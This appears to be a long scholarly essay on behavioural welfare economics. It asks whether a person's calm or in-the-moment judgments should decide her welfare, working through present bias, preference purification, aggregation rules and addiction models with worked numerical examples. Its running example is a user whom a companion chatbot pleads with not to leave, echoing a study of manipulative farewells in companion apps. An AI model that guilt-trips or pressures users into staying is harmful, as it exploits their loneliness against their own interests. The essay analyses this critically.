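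Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present focus", because calling it a "bias" assumes that the behaviour is a mistake. Other models predict similar behaviour without inconsistent preferences. For instance, wanting a reward now can be sensible if it may vanish before it arrives. In models of temptation, a person's preferences stay the same, but a tempting option makes her worse off because refusing it takes effort. The plea might then have made the user's evening worse even if she had left at 23:20. In the present-bias model, by contrast, a temptation that she refuses does her no harm. If the temptation models are right, looking only at the users who stayed would miss any harm to those who left.

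The formula also corrects for time but not for state. Suppose Ruth values ninety minutes of company at 6 when she is calm and at 9 when she is lonely. With β set to 1 and the lonely value used, staying is worth 9 − 8 = +1, so the long-run criterion favours staying. Choosing between 6 and 9 requires deciding whether to trust her calm estimate or what she reports when lonely, which is the original disagreement. The criterion is therefore most useful where both sides agree what the immediate gain is worth, as when someone watches another episode of a series they know well or puts off a tax return.

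The −2 also doesn't represent Ruth's mood the next morning. U_t adds up only what is still to come, and by 08:00 the gain of 6 is in the past, so the sum contains only the loss of 8. If Ruth judges the evening by how she feels at breakfast, her verdict will be harsher than the one based on the long-run criterion.

### The case for the in-the-moment verdict

Ruth has one obvious advantage at 23:30, which is that she is having the experience.

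1. Part of what an experience is worth lies in how it feels.
2. People forecast and remember such feelings poorly from another state.
3. So the person in the hot state knows something about the experience's worth that she doesn't know when calm.
4. Therefore the in-the-moment verdict has more authority.

The first three steps of the argument are sound, but the fourth goes too far. Ruth knows best what the company is like, but her verdict on staying must also take account of what 08:00 will be like, which she is poorly placed to judge. Her wish to continue is also not reliable evidence that she is enjoying herself, since the manipulative farewells in the companion-app study kept people from leaving without any sign that enjoyment was the reason. It is better to ask her whether she is enjoying this than whether she wants to go on.

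How much Ruth's testimony settles also depends on what well-being is. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine a man called Norman, an altruist who thinks that governments waste money. After a flood, his government taxes him $100 to help families who lost their homes. He would gladly have paid for that, but he never finds out where the money went. The tax has made him worse off if well-being consists only in how life feels, but better off if it consists in getting what he wants. Ruth, by contrast, may feel good without getting what she wants. If she wants to comfort someone who is really hurt, the warmth she feels at 23:30 can't establish that she has done so.

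A different defence of the hot verdict attacks the reputation of the calm one.

1. Calm people plan, but they also worry about rules, appearances and what others would think.
2. A verdict that comes from timidity, conformity or a need for control has no special claim to represent the person.
3. Therefore calmness alone gives a verdict no authority, and an impulse may express better what the person cares about.

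The economist Thomas Schelling resisted the assumption that an outsider should always support the person who makes the rules. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, he recalled a scene from an early film of *Moby-Dick* in which men hold Captain Ahab down and cauterise the stump of his leg while he begs them not to. Most viewers take it for granted that the men are right. Schelling asked whose wishes the men ought to respect, since an Ahab who was grateful later would no longer be the one being burned.

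In *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* (1991), Tyler Cowen argues that writers on self-control have sided too readily with the part of a person that makes rules. People also try to loosen their own rules, as when a shy man has a drink before a party. Daniel Read's *Which Side Are You On?* (2006) treats the choice between the far-sighted and the short-sighted side as an ethical question that needs an argument. The far-sighted side can be wrong, as when a dieter who has already lost too much weight makes her strictest rules while she isn't hungry, then acts more sensibly when hunger makes her break them.

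These cases show that a calm verdict can be a bad one, but they don't show that being in a hot state improves a verdict. The dieter is right to eat because she needs food. In Ruth's case, the reason for her disapproval matters. When she says "I was useless at work", she is reporting a harm. When she says "It's pathetic to talk to a chatbot", she may only be reporting what she thinks her colleagues would say, and she might reject that standard if asked about it.

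Nomy Arpaly goes further in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000) and *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), and argues that acting against a considered judgment can be the right thing to do. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to report Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and sets out to do so. When two armed men ask who is on his raft, he can't bring himself to tell them, and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong. Arpaly holds that he still deserves praise, because months of Jim's company have made him respond to Jim as a person, even though the morality he professes doesn't recognize Jim as one.

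1. People sometimes respond to good reasons that their considered judgment leaves out.
2. In such cases, acting against the judgment is better than acting on it.
3. Therefore a considered verdict does not automatically outrank an impulse.

Arpaly also gives a less dramatic case. Emily has always judged that she should do a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and unhappy in response to things that make the course wrong for her. She leaves on an impulse and thinks herself foolish for it, but the impulse was more reasonable than her judgment that she should stay.

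The argument succeeds, but Huck and Emily are right because of what they responded to, and a strong feeling alone would not have made them right. Ruth's case therefore depends on what moved her at 23:20. If her calm plans leave no room for company and she badly needs some, her wish to stay may resemble Emily's unhappiness. If the plea moved her because somebody seemed hurt when nobody was, she responded to a reason that didn't exist.

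### A test case: pain relief in labour

The childbirth study that Loewenstein used, Christensen-Szalanski's *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (1984), provides a real conflict against which to test these arguments. It tracked women's preferences about anaesthesia about a month before the birth, in early labour, in active labour and about a month after the birth. The women generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia until active labour, when the reversal that Loewenstein described occurred. About a month after the birth, they again preferred to avoid it, this time for their next delivery.

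As the title indicates, Christensen-Szalanski approached the shift through discounting, in which relief gains weight relative to later benefits as the pain gets closer. On that reading, the long-run criterion favours going without pain relief. But the women's preference hadn't changed in early labour, when severe pain was perhaps only hours away. It changed when the pain came, which fits a change of state at least as well as impatience. And if labour hurts more than a woman expected, setting β to 1 doesn't make her request for relief a mistake.

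The calm verdict's persistence before and after the birth supports it less than it seems to, because nobody was in labour on either occasion and the same failure to appreciate the pain could explain both answers. The answer after the birth was also about a different delivery. A woman can be glad that she had an anaesthetic and still hope to manage without one next time, so her answer doesn't show the regret that Bratman's condition requires. The preferences also don't show whether a woman in labour disowned her wish for relief, as the unwilling addict disowns his craving, or accepted it.

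The argument from direct experience is strongest here, because the pain is most of what is at stake and the woman who feels it knows it best. Effects on recovery or on the baby matter too, but a midwife can describe them during labour, whereas nobody can make a calm woman feel the pain in advance. So if a woman understands the options and asks for relief, her request has the stronger claim, at least if she has not arranged otherwise beforehand. Schelling discussed a woman who asks her obstetrician in advance to withhold the anaesthetic even if she begs for it. The obstetrician then has to weigh her instruction about which verdict to obey, as well as her preference about pain.

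### The dispute over the inner rational agent

Many economists would like to avoid choosing between verdicts by finding a single true preference underneath them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this method preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. An economist treats inconsistent choices as errors and tries to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In Ruth's case, the economist would hope to find that one of her two verdicts reflects her real preference and the other is a distortion.

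Infante and colleagues reject this, arguing that purifiers treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

1. Purification gives an answer only if error-free reasoning would lead the person to one preference that doesn't vary with context.
2. Neither psychology nor the theory of rational choice gives a general reason to expect that it would.
3. Therefore, where choices vary with context, there may be no true preference for the economist to recover.

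Infante and colleagues support the second premise with a character called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If reasoning shows that fruit is better, SuperReasoner will take the fruit. But he may know everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit and still find that neither outweighs the other. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following that pull.

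They make a similar point about the Amsterdam snack experiment. The time of day when a worker orders is no good reason to want a different snack a week later, so the pattern of choices seems irrational. But that doesn't establish whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

Asking the person again may not help either. Leonard Savage, who developed a standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, found that his own choices between two pairs of gambles violated his theory. He restated the problem, trusted his answer to the new version and changed one of his original choices. Infante and colleagues reply that restating the problem only added to his conflicting inclinations, and that he then chose which one to follow. That was a reasonable thing to do, but nothing shows that it uncovered a unique truth. The same goes for Ruth's verdict after a month, if she has learned nothing new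 by then.

Those who raise the objection accept that it has limits. They agree that a household that overpays for identical electricity has made a mistake, because the prices can be ranked objectively. They also allow that a model with a "hot" automatic mode and a "cold" reasoning mode may reasonably describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, though they say it doesn't follow that the cold mode always produces coherent preferences. They are more sceptical when economists extend such models to everyday inconsistencies.

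The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work they had criticised, replied that one can sometimes identify a person's purified preference without assuming that there is an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argues that these ordinary facts are enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets.

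Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding detail to the example. Their Joe cares about both his health and life's small pleasures. He admires resoluteness but thinks there is a place for spontaneity. In the cafeteria, he weighs all this and chooses cake. Looking at his waistline in the mirror, he weighs it again and regrets the cake. If he had been short of money for cake in the cafeteria, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self raises the same problem, because his answer may depend on where he is when he gives it.

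This is a good reply to anyone who relies on regret alone. If the app had locked Ruth out at 23:20, she might well have been sorry at 23:30. But Infante and colleagues changed the example to answer it. They removed the word "binges" and gave Joe a considered belief in spontaneity. Their version therefore lacks the evidence against choosing the cake that there would be if Joe thought of his eating as a binge and wished he could stop while doing it. The dispute depends partly on which of these descriptions fits the person in the cafeteria.

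A later defence of purification relies on what philosophers such as John Broome describe as requirements of rationality, and makes no claim about inner mental processes. These requirements concern how a person's attitudes fit together, not how she arrived at them. If someone intends to reach a goal, believes that a certain step is necessary and up to her, and doesn't intend to take it, her attitudes clash.

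1. A person's attitudes can clash, whether or not any inner process exists that would have made them coherent.
2. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes satisfied the requirements of rationality but otherwise changed as little as possible.
3. Therefore purification doesn't need an inner rational agent.

This answers the charge that purification rests on imaginary psychology. But it often fails to produce a verdict. Suppose that at 23:30 Ruth intends to be rested for the morning, believes she must leave now to manage it, and intends to stay. She could restore coherence either by deciding to leave or by giving up on being rested. Each repair changes one intention, so coherence alone doesn't favor either. General evidence that sleep is good for people might break the tie, but then the verdict would rest on that evidence rather than on her own attitudes.

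A further limit is that the clash has to exist at one time. If Ruth has stopped caring about the morning by 23:30 and cares about it again at 08:00, she may be coherent on both occasions, with nothing to repair. Structural rationality therefore helps much less with people whose judgment has changed than with people who act against their own current judgment.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains why it is difficult to look for a person's hidden preference under either of two interpretations. If the preference is an actual state of mind, every inconsistent choice is a case of weakness of will, which is hard to believe. If it is only what she would want under better conditions, it may be a poor guide to her interests now. For example, if she already knew everything, she might not want to read, but that doesn't mean reading is worthless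 to her today.

Thoma's solution is to start with the person's more basic desires about features of the options, such as Ruth's desires for company and for rest. A choice can be mistaken if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with the information she has. If no such mistake explains why her choices vary, her desires may not be precise enough to rank ninety minutes of company against ninety minutes of sleep, and it is then indeterminate which option is better for her. Thoma grants that a perfectly rational person might have to settle on one ranking anyway, since someone could exploit her inconsistency to inflict a sure loss. But an arbitrary ranking would not show what is better for Ruth as she is.

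Thoma's account fits the hardest version of Ruth's case better than purification does. It explains how two informed verdicts can differ without either being an error, and it still allows for mistakes. It also leaves some pairs of options determinate. If staying had brought Ruth neither company nor anything else she wanted, leaving would have been better by both of her desires.

### Which arguments survive, and for which cases

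Several of the arguments give authority to the calm verdict or the in-the-moment verdict under particular conditions, but none does so in every case. Someone judging a case therefore has to find out which of those conditions holds.

| What the evidence shows | Verdict with the stronger claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The person wished, while acting, that she could stop | Calm | She held that verdict at the time as well |
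| One verdict rests on a false belief or omits something she cares about | The other verdict, if it is free of such faults | It takes account of what matters to her |
| Both states agree on what the immediate gain is worth, and she only gives it extra weight because it is immediate | Calm, with some doubt | The long-run criterion applies, if persistence is the right standard |
| The main thing at stake is how the experience feels, as with severe pain | In the moment | She has the best evidence of the feeling |
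| The calm verdict comes from shame or from a rule that she would reject on examination | In the moment, if she was responding to a good reason | Calmness gives such a rule no authority |
| She considered the same things both times and stood by each verdict when she gave it | Neither | Her desires may not rank the options |

Some cases will meet two of these conditions at once. For example, a person in severe pain may also have a false belief about the treatment, and correcting it should come before any appeal to how the pain feels.

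The last row of the table matters most for Ruth, as long as the app told her nothing false and she did not wish at 23:30 that she could leave. In that case the endorsement test has no determinate result, because nothing in her own attitudes ranks one verdict above the other. A critic could still object to the plea on other grounds, for example that it made leaving unpleasant for everyone who said goodnight. That objection concerns how the app treats its users, and it would hold even if Ruth were delighted to have stayed.

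## Rules for combining verdicts that conflict

If none of Ruth's verdicts has authority over the others, a judge can still try to combine them. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for this, and it makes sense to start with those that require the fewest value judgments. A judge would first discard verdicts that rest on mistakes, then check whether the remaining ones agree, and weigh them against each other only if they don't.

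In this invented example, Ruth scores staying against leaving at four moments. A positive number means she thinks staying was better, a negative number means she thinks leaving would have been, and the size shows how strongly she feels.

| Moment | Staying compared with leaving |
|---|---|
| Before, at 23:00 | −2 |
| During, at 23:30 | +5 |
| The next morning, at 08:00 | −4 |
| A month later | −1 |

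### Discarding mistaken verdicts

Throwing out the +5 as biased because Ruth really wants to sleep is circular if the only evidence of what she really wants is what she says when she is calm. Bernheim and Taubinsky call this problem the circularity trap. Economists identify biased choices by their conflict with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't biased.

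A mathematical model of behaviour can't break the circle, because it allows several interpretations. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) lists five for the present-bias formula. In the earlier example, staying brings Ruth a gain of 6 that evening and a loss of 8 the next day. On the usual interpretation, she is too attracted to immediate rewards, and staying is really worth −2 to her. On another, she worries too much about the distant future when she makes plans, and staying is really worth the +1.2 she gives it that evening. Both predict that she will plan to leave and then stay, so her choices can't show which is right.

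Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a framework in 2009 that tries to avoid this problem by looking for errors of understanding. In Bernheim and Taubinsky's account of it, a choice is a mistake if the person would choose differently when the menu or its presentation changed, and if her choice relies on a view of the options or their results that conflicts with information she has. Both conditions are needed because a reversal alone doesn't show which choice was wrong, and people who misunderstand their options sometimes still choose correctly. If the misunderstanding affects only one of two conflicting choices, a judge can discard that choice without knowing what the person truly prefers.

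Under the framework, a judge can't overrule Ruth about what matters for its own sake. If she thinks at 23:30 that company is worth more than sleep, the judge may disagree but can't call her view a mistake. But if she thinks the chatbot will suffer when she leaves, she is wrong about what will happen. Attributing her decision to weakness of will isn't enough to overrule her, because that assumes her calm aims are her real ones.

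This step can settle the case. If the +5 depends on the belief that the chatbot would suffer, the three remaining scores all favour leaving. If instead the −4 depends on a false belief that the app charged her for the extra time, the remaining scores total +2, which favours staying. Correcting the belief and asking her again would be better still, since she might hold the same view for other reasons. The judge should do this without pointing out that she has contradicted herself, because Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that people who are shown their inconsistencies may change an answer just to satisfy the questioner.

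A judge could also discard too many verdicts. Forecasts of one's own feelings are beliefs about results, and the experiments on the hot-cold empathy gap found that people make errors in both states. A judge could use those findings to throw out Ruth's 23:00 verdict for underestimating her loneliness and her 23:30 verdict for misjudging how she would feel the next morning. Bernheim and Taubinsky guard against this by presuming that a choice deserves respect unless there is clear evidence that it was misinformed. By that standard, a judge would need evidence about Ruth's own forecasts, not just a general finding about other people.

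Some conflicts remain because there is nothing to correct. For example, studies have found that the weather at the time of a decision affects what people choose, even when the consequences come later. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that nobody has objective grounds for saying that rain distorts these choices and sunshine doesn't, or the reverse.

### Requiring the remaining verdicts to agree

The next rule is unanimity, under which one option is better than another if at least one remaining verdict ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Bernheim and Rangel's version uses choices, so x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They proved that only this relation has no cycles, respects choices that never vary, and doesn't classify as a mistake any choice that survived the first step.

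Unanimity gives no answer for Ruth, because one of her scores is positive and three are negative. It fails whenever a hot and a cold verdict conflict, unless the first step removes one side. A person's verdicts often conflict even without a change of state. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, at least 44% of the workers who were full on both occasions switched to an unhealthy snack when they chose again. Unanimity couldn't rank fruit against the unhealthy snack for those workers.

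Collecting more verdicts makes agreement harder to reach. If verdicts were independent and equally likely to go either way, two would agree half the time, and four would all agree only one time in eight. One person's verdicts aren't independent, so the real figures will differ, but adding a verdict still can't turn disagreement into agreement.

The rule can still reach narrower conclusions. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe Norma, who prefers salad when she thinks about lunch in advance and pizza at lunchtime. Suppose that in advance she would need 74 cents to accept pizza instead of salad, and that at lunchtime she would need 49 cents to accept salad instead of pizza. Then, by both standards, salad plus 50 cents is better than pizza, and pizza plus 75 cents is better than salad.

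A judge can do something similar for Ruth by considering more options. Suppose the chatbot could have given her a warm ten-minute goodbye, which she would score at the four moments as 0, +5, 0 and 0 relative to leaving at once. At every moment, the goodbye is at least as good as either staying for ninety minutes or leaving at once. Unanimity then supports the criticism that the app could easily have treated her better, although it still can't rank staying against leaving.

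### Giving the verdicts weights

If the verdicts still conflict, someone has to decide how much each should count. In their working paper *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Naik and Reck (2024) treat this like the problem of weighing one person's gains against another's losses. They assume that there is a correct ranking of what the person should choose, that her choices are consistent as long as the decision frame stays the same, and that her choices match the correct ranking in at least one frame, though the judge doesn't know which.

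Under these assumptions, a frame can change Ruth's judgment but not what is good for her. So the frame has to be the state in which she judges the evening. Her loneliness during the evening is part of what she is judging, and it may really make company more valuable. Critics of the inner rational agent would reject the assumption that a correct ranking exists. Naik and Reck answer that assuming an unknown ranking is less ambitious than claiming to know it, and they allow that it may be impossible to discover.

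They then add a requirement of consistency for choices under uncertainty, called independence. If a judge prefers one mixture of weights to another, blending the same third mixture into both must not reverse the preference. Together with some technical conditions, this leads to a weighted sum:

W = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Each s is one of Ruth's scores, each w is the weight on that score, and the weights add up to 1. Staying is better if W is positive. With equal weights, the scores total −2, an average of −0.5, so leaving is better. If her score during the evening were +8 instead of +5, the total would be +1 and staying would be better. A more gripping plea could raise her evening score that much without making the next morning any easier.

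If the judge keeps only the verdicts from 23:30 and 08:00 and gives them weights of w and 1 − w, the weighted sum is 5w − 4(1 − w), or 9w − 4. Staying is better if w is more than 4/9, about 44%.

A weight can be a probability or an ethical judgment. As a probability, 4/9 means the judge should favour staying if there is more than a 44% chance that Ruth's 23:30 verdict is correct. Evidence could in principle change that probability. As an ethical judgment, the weight is how much her 23:30 view deserves to count, and people could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact.

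Researchers have tried to infer weights from the choices of similar people who seem free of the bias, from the situations in which people prefer to make their choices, and from existing policies. Naik and Reck concede that all of these methods depend on untestable value judgments. Giving the most weight to the verdict a person reaches most often would also be a mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that if the conditions that cause errors are common, the unusual choices may be the better guide. For example, Ruth may be lonely six nights a week and judge the app more accurately on the seventh.

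### Planning for the worst case

A judge who can't settle on one set of weights may be able to say which sets are plausible. Under Naik and Reck's other main rule, the judge finds the lowest weighted score each option gets from any plausible set, then picks the option whose lowest score is highest.

If every set of weights is plausible, the judge can put all the weight on Ruth's worst score. Staying then scores −4, and leaving, the zero point, scores 0. This resembles John Rawls's principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, with Ruth's states in place of the members.

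The rule is less severe if the judge has a best guess. Suppose the guess is an equal split between 23:30 and 08:00. If the true weight on 23:30 could be as low as 0.45, the worst result for staying is 5 × 0.45 − 4 × 0.55 = +0.05, and staying just wins. If the weight could be as low as 0.40, the worst result is −0.4, and leaving wins. For staying to win, the judge must be confident that the weight on 23:30 is above 4/9, rather than just think it probably is.

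Naik and Reck also describe a compromise in which the judge uses a single set of weights but marks an option down when the verdicts on it are far apart. With equal weights, staying averages +0.5, but its variance, the average squared distance of the two scores from that average, is 20.25. Subtracting even a twentieth of the variance lowers its score to about −0.5. A judge who penalises disagreement could therefore favour leaving even though staying has the higher average.

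This caution protects Ruth from an outcome that she strongly condemns in one of her verdicts. But the judge is choosing caution for her, and if her 23:30 verdict was right, she misses an evening that was worth having.

### Treating the selves as a group

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses similar arithmetic for a different reason. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he considers decisions that may change what a person values. He wrote the book after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adoption. He proposes that a person facing such a decision should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values.

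Pettigrew chooses for the collective by combining the person's present beliefs about what will happen with a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. A project description from the University of Bristol compares this to combining climate scientists' judgments into one estimate of future sea level. The comparison is imperfect because the actual sea level could prove a scientist wrong, while there may be no comparable fact that shows one of Ruth's selves is wrong about company and sleep. Naik and Reck's weights can express doubt about which verdict is correct, but averaging the selves' values doesn't require any self to be mistaken.

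The average can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. "Staying ninety minutes" covers evenings before an important meeting and evenings before a day off, and Ruth's selves may differ about which of these matters. Pettigrew solves this by having the selves value outcomes described in enough detail to settle everything any of them cares about. For Ruth, the description would have to include whether she had a meeting and whether anyone was hurt when she left.

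His use of present beliefs suits a person making a decision, but it is risky when that person is in a hot state. At 23:20, Ruth may take her 08:00 self's values into account and still underestimate how tired that self will be. Someone judging the case afterwards can use what actually happened.

It is also unclear whether a lonely evening creates a new self in the relevant sense. Becoming a parent or emigrating can change a person's values for decades, while Ruth's longing fades within hours. If brief moods count as selves, the judge needs a way to decide how many there were and how much weight to give each. Pettigrew treats the weights as a separate question, and much of his book is about how to set them.

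### When equal weights give the long-run view

One option is to give every self equal weight. Naik and Reck prove that, under certain conditions, this produces the same ranking as the long-run criterion, even if present bias isn't an error.

In their model, each self counts the pleasure or pain of its own period in full and multiplies that of every other period by the same factor β, including past periods, which the usual formula leaves out. The earlier example has a gain of 6 in the evening, a loss of 8 the next day and β = 0.6.

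| Self | Calculation | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| That evening | 6 − 0.6 × 8 | +1.2 |
| The next day | 0.6 × 6 − 8 | −4.4 |
| Both, equally weighted | 1.6 × (6 − 8) | −3.2 |

The gain and the loss each count once in full and once at 0.6, so the present bias cancels out. The total is 1.6 times the long-run value of −2, so it always has the same sign as the long-run value. The judge can also give any weight to an earlier self who only plans ahead, because that self already ranks the options by their long-run value.

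The result depends on every present-biased self having the same β, and a hot state is likely to break that condition. Suppose β is 0.6 when Ruth is lonely and 0.9 the next morning, and staying brings a gain of 7 and a loss of 8. The evening self values staying at 7 − 4.8 = +2.2, and the morning self at 6.3 − 8 = −1.7. Adding the two values with equal weights gives +0.5, which favours staying, although the long-run value is −1. So the proof supports the long-run criterion for someone who is always equally impatient, but gives it much less support for someone whose impatience varies with her mood.

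The later self must also care about the past. If the gain were 9, the loss 8 and β 0.6, staying would have a long-run value of +1. But a morning self who ignored last night's pleasure would count only the loss of 8, and adding that −8 to the evening self's +4.2 would give −3.8. Bernheim points out that choices can't show how people value past experiences, since nobody can choose to change the past. A judge working with verdicts can at least ask Ruth whether she still thinks the pleasure was worth something.

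### Comparing strength of feeling

Every rule that trades one verdict off against another requires scores to mean the same thing in different states. Unanimity does not require this because it uses only the direction of each verdict.

| Rule | Result for Ruth's four scores | What it assumes about strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | None | Nothing |
| Weighted total, over states or selves | Leaving, if the weights are equal | One point is worth the same at every moment |
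| Worst case, with all weights plausible | Leaving | One point is worth the same, and the zero point is equally good at every moment |

The worst-case rule can favour a different option if the zero point changes. If staying is the zero point, Ruth's scores for leaving are +2, −5, +4 and +1. The worst score for leaving is now −5, so staying wins, although Ruth's opinions haven't changed. A weighted total still favours the same option, because changing the zero point only reverses the total's sign.

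Naik and Reck suggest measuring from a situation in which the person would be equally well off by the standards of every state and extra money would be worth the same by all of them. The judge could then ask how much money would be as good as each outcome. Such a situation is hard to find for Ruth, because an evening alone may be miserable by her standards when lonely and pleasant by her standards when calm. Loneliness can also make company more valuable relative to money, so a higher price at 23:30 doesn't show how much better off the company makes her. Money also fails as a measure if, as in Naik and Reck's example of addiction, a person in one state would spend it on something that is bad for her by the standards of another.

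Asking for scores out of ten doesn't remove the difficulty. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that people have to decide what the numbers on such a scale mean, and may reinterpret them when their circumstances change. Ruth's +5 could reflect a strong feeling, or she might be using bigger numbers because she is upset. Bernheim has argued that no data could fully separate a change in how people feel from a change in how they use the scale.

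Rough comparisons may still be possible. If at 23:30 Ruth would give up a whole night's sleep for the conversation, but at 08:00 she wouldn't skip breakfast to undo it, the first feeling was probably stronger. Such evidence is probably too coarse to tell +5 from +8, so a judge shouldn't rely on a total that a three-point difference would reverse. Ruth's equal-weight total is −2 if she scores the evening at +5, but +1 if she scores it at +8.

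### Cutting up time

Equal weights are also less neutral than they sound, because someone first has to decide how many verdicts to count. If the judge asked Ruth three times during the ninety minutes and she answered +5 each time, the total would rise from −2 to +8. It would fall to −10 if the judge instead asked her three times the next day and she answered −4 each time.

The judge could give the hot and cold states equal weight instead of giving each moment equal weight. Ruth's three verdicts outside the chat average about −2.3. Averaging that with the +5 from the chat gives about +1.3, which favors staying. This treats the tired 08:00 verdict as cold, which may be wrong. If the judge instead weighted each verdict by how long she held it, a month of mild regret could outweigh anything she felt in one evening.

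Even unanimity depends on how the person is divided into selves, because a finer division may reveal a moment when the person dissented. In the economic models, the selves don't have to correspond to dates. Bernheim reports that Asheim assigned a separate self to each point in a decision tree and reached strikingly different conclusions about welfare from those based on one self per date. Some points in such a tree are never reached, so Ruth at 23:30 after logging off would have a say even though that situation never occurred.

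No way of dividing time is correct for every purpose. A judge can reduce the risk of bias by first choosing the moments, then hearing the scores, and then checking whether other reasonable divisions give the same answer, which they don't in Ruth's case.

### Refusing to rank the outcomes

The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, avoids these problems by having the judge evaluate people's opportunities instead. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he argues that it is good for people to have more opportunities to get what they want, whether or not their wants are consistent. One set of options offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and something more. The criterion doesn't determine which option a person should take. Sugden has in mind a responsible person who treats all her actions as her own, including past ones she wouldn't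 choose now.

Bernheim counts opportunity-based proposals among the more radical departures from conventional welfare economics. Applying the opportunity criterion to Ruth requires no scores, weights or divisions of time. She could leave at 23:20, before the plea, and still could after it. If the app had locked her out for her own good without her asking, it would have reduced her opportunities, even if she had been grateful the next morning.

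The opportunity criterion could also support a complaint about a false offer. If the chatbot had promised to tell Ruth something important and had nothing to tell, she would have stayed for an option that didn't exist. But the criterion gives little basis for objecting to pressure that leaves all the options open and misrepresents none of them. A plea of that kind would pass even if Ruth had disapproved of staying at all four moments, so the criterion can't replace a test of whether she endorses the plea's effect on her.

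## Addiction: when the calm verdict is rare or has itself changed

Ruth is calm for most of the day, so anyone who wants her calm verdict only has to wait. The wait can be much longer with an addicted person. Places, smells and moods that people associate with a drug bring back the craving, and heavy users may spend most of their time craving the drug, feeling its effects or recovering from it. Long use may also change what they value when they are calm, so that even the calm verdict is partly a product of the drug.

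*Day-to-day fluctuations in craving and the value of drugs and food* followed 67 patients with opioid use disorder by smartphone for 28 days. It identified a distinct craving state associated with exposure to drug cues and drug use. Urges for drugs and food rose and fell largely independently of each other, so the craving state wasn't a general increase in appetite.

Loewenstein contrasts passing states with lasting tastes, but addiction can combine them, because a person's readiness to enter a passing state may last for years. One drinker may crave drink more often after ten years than after one, but disapprove of his drinking just as firmly. Another may come to regard drinking as the best part of his life even when he is calm, so that his calm verdict has changed. Economists and neuroscientists have proposed three main accounts of what happens to such people, and each leads to a different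 view of whoever sells them the drink.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988), the best-known economic account, treats an addict as someone whose judgment has not failed and who is carrying out a consistent plan to get the most out of life over time.

A simplified version of their model needs one extra quantity, the stock of past use S. If c is use in the current period and a share d of the stock fades each period, then:

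S_{t+1} = (1 − d)S_t + c_t

A larger stock of past use makes the person worse off at any given level of current use, because of tolerance and ill health, but it also makes each further dose worth more compared with going without. The person foresees both effects and picks the path of use with the highest total value. If past use raises the value of a further dose enough, use today leads to more use tomorrow, which is what Becker and Murphy mean by addiction. The model also explains why people end strong addictions by stopping all at once. Moderate use is unstable, so consumption tends to climb to a high level or fall to nothing.

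Suppose Sam decides at twenty whether to start smoking, and if he doesn't start then, he never will. Smoking brings him a gain of 4 while he is young. Later the habit brings a loss of 8 whether or not he keeps smoking, but continuing gives him relief worth 6. His later life then scores −2 if he smokes and −8 if he stops, compared with 0 if he had never started. Starting is worth 4 − 2 = +2 overall, so he starts, and he never has a good enough reason to stop.

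At fifty, Sam can truthfully say that he would be better off now if he had never smoked. That doesn't show he was wrong at twenty, because by fifty he has already had the gain of 4. So if the model describes Sam, the tobacco company didn't exploit him by selling him cigarettes, since it didn't take advantage of a weakness in his judgment. It could still have exploited him by lying about the later cost. If that cost was really 11, starting was worth 4 − 5 = −1, and he wouldn't have started if he had known.

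Drug use responds to prices and to information about harm, as the model predicts. But Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, collect facts that fit the model badly. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. People often relapse after the worst of withdrawal is over, when they have already endured most of the hardship of quitting. Some addicts call their drug use a mistake while they are using, which someone who always does what he judges best could never sincerely say.

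### How present bias changes the conclusion

In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2000) add present bias to Becker and Murphy's model. Sam's decision at twenty then depends on β, the weight he gives to everything in the future.

| Later cost of the habit | Value of starting, no present bias | Value of starting, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 − 2 = +2 | 4 − 0.6 × 2 = +2.8 |
| 11 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 0.6 × 5 = +1 |

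When the later harm is 11, Sam starts smoking only if he is present-biased. An observer who sees him smoking at fifty can't tell whether he planned well and the harm was 8, or planned badly and it was 11, because in both cases he keeps smoking for the same relief.

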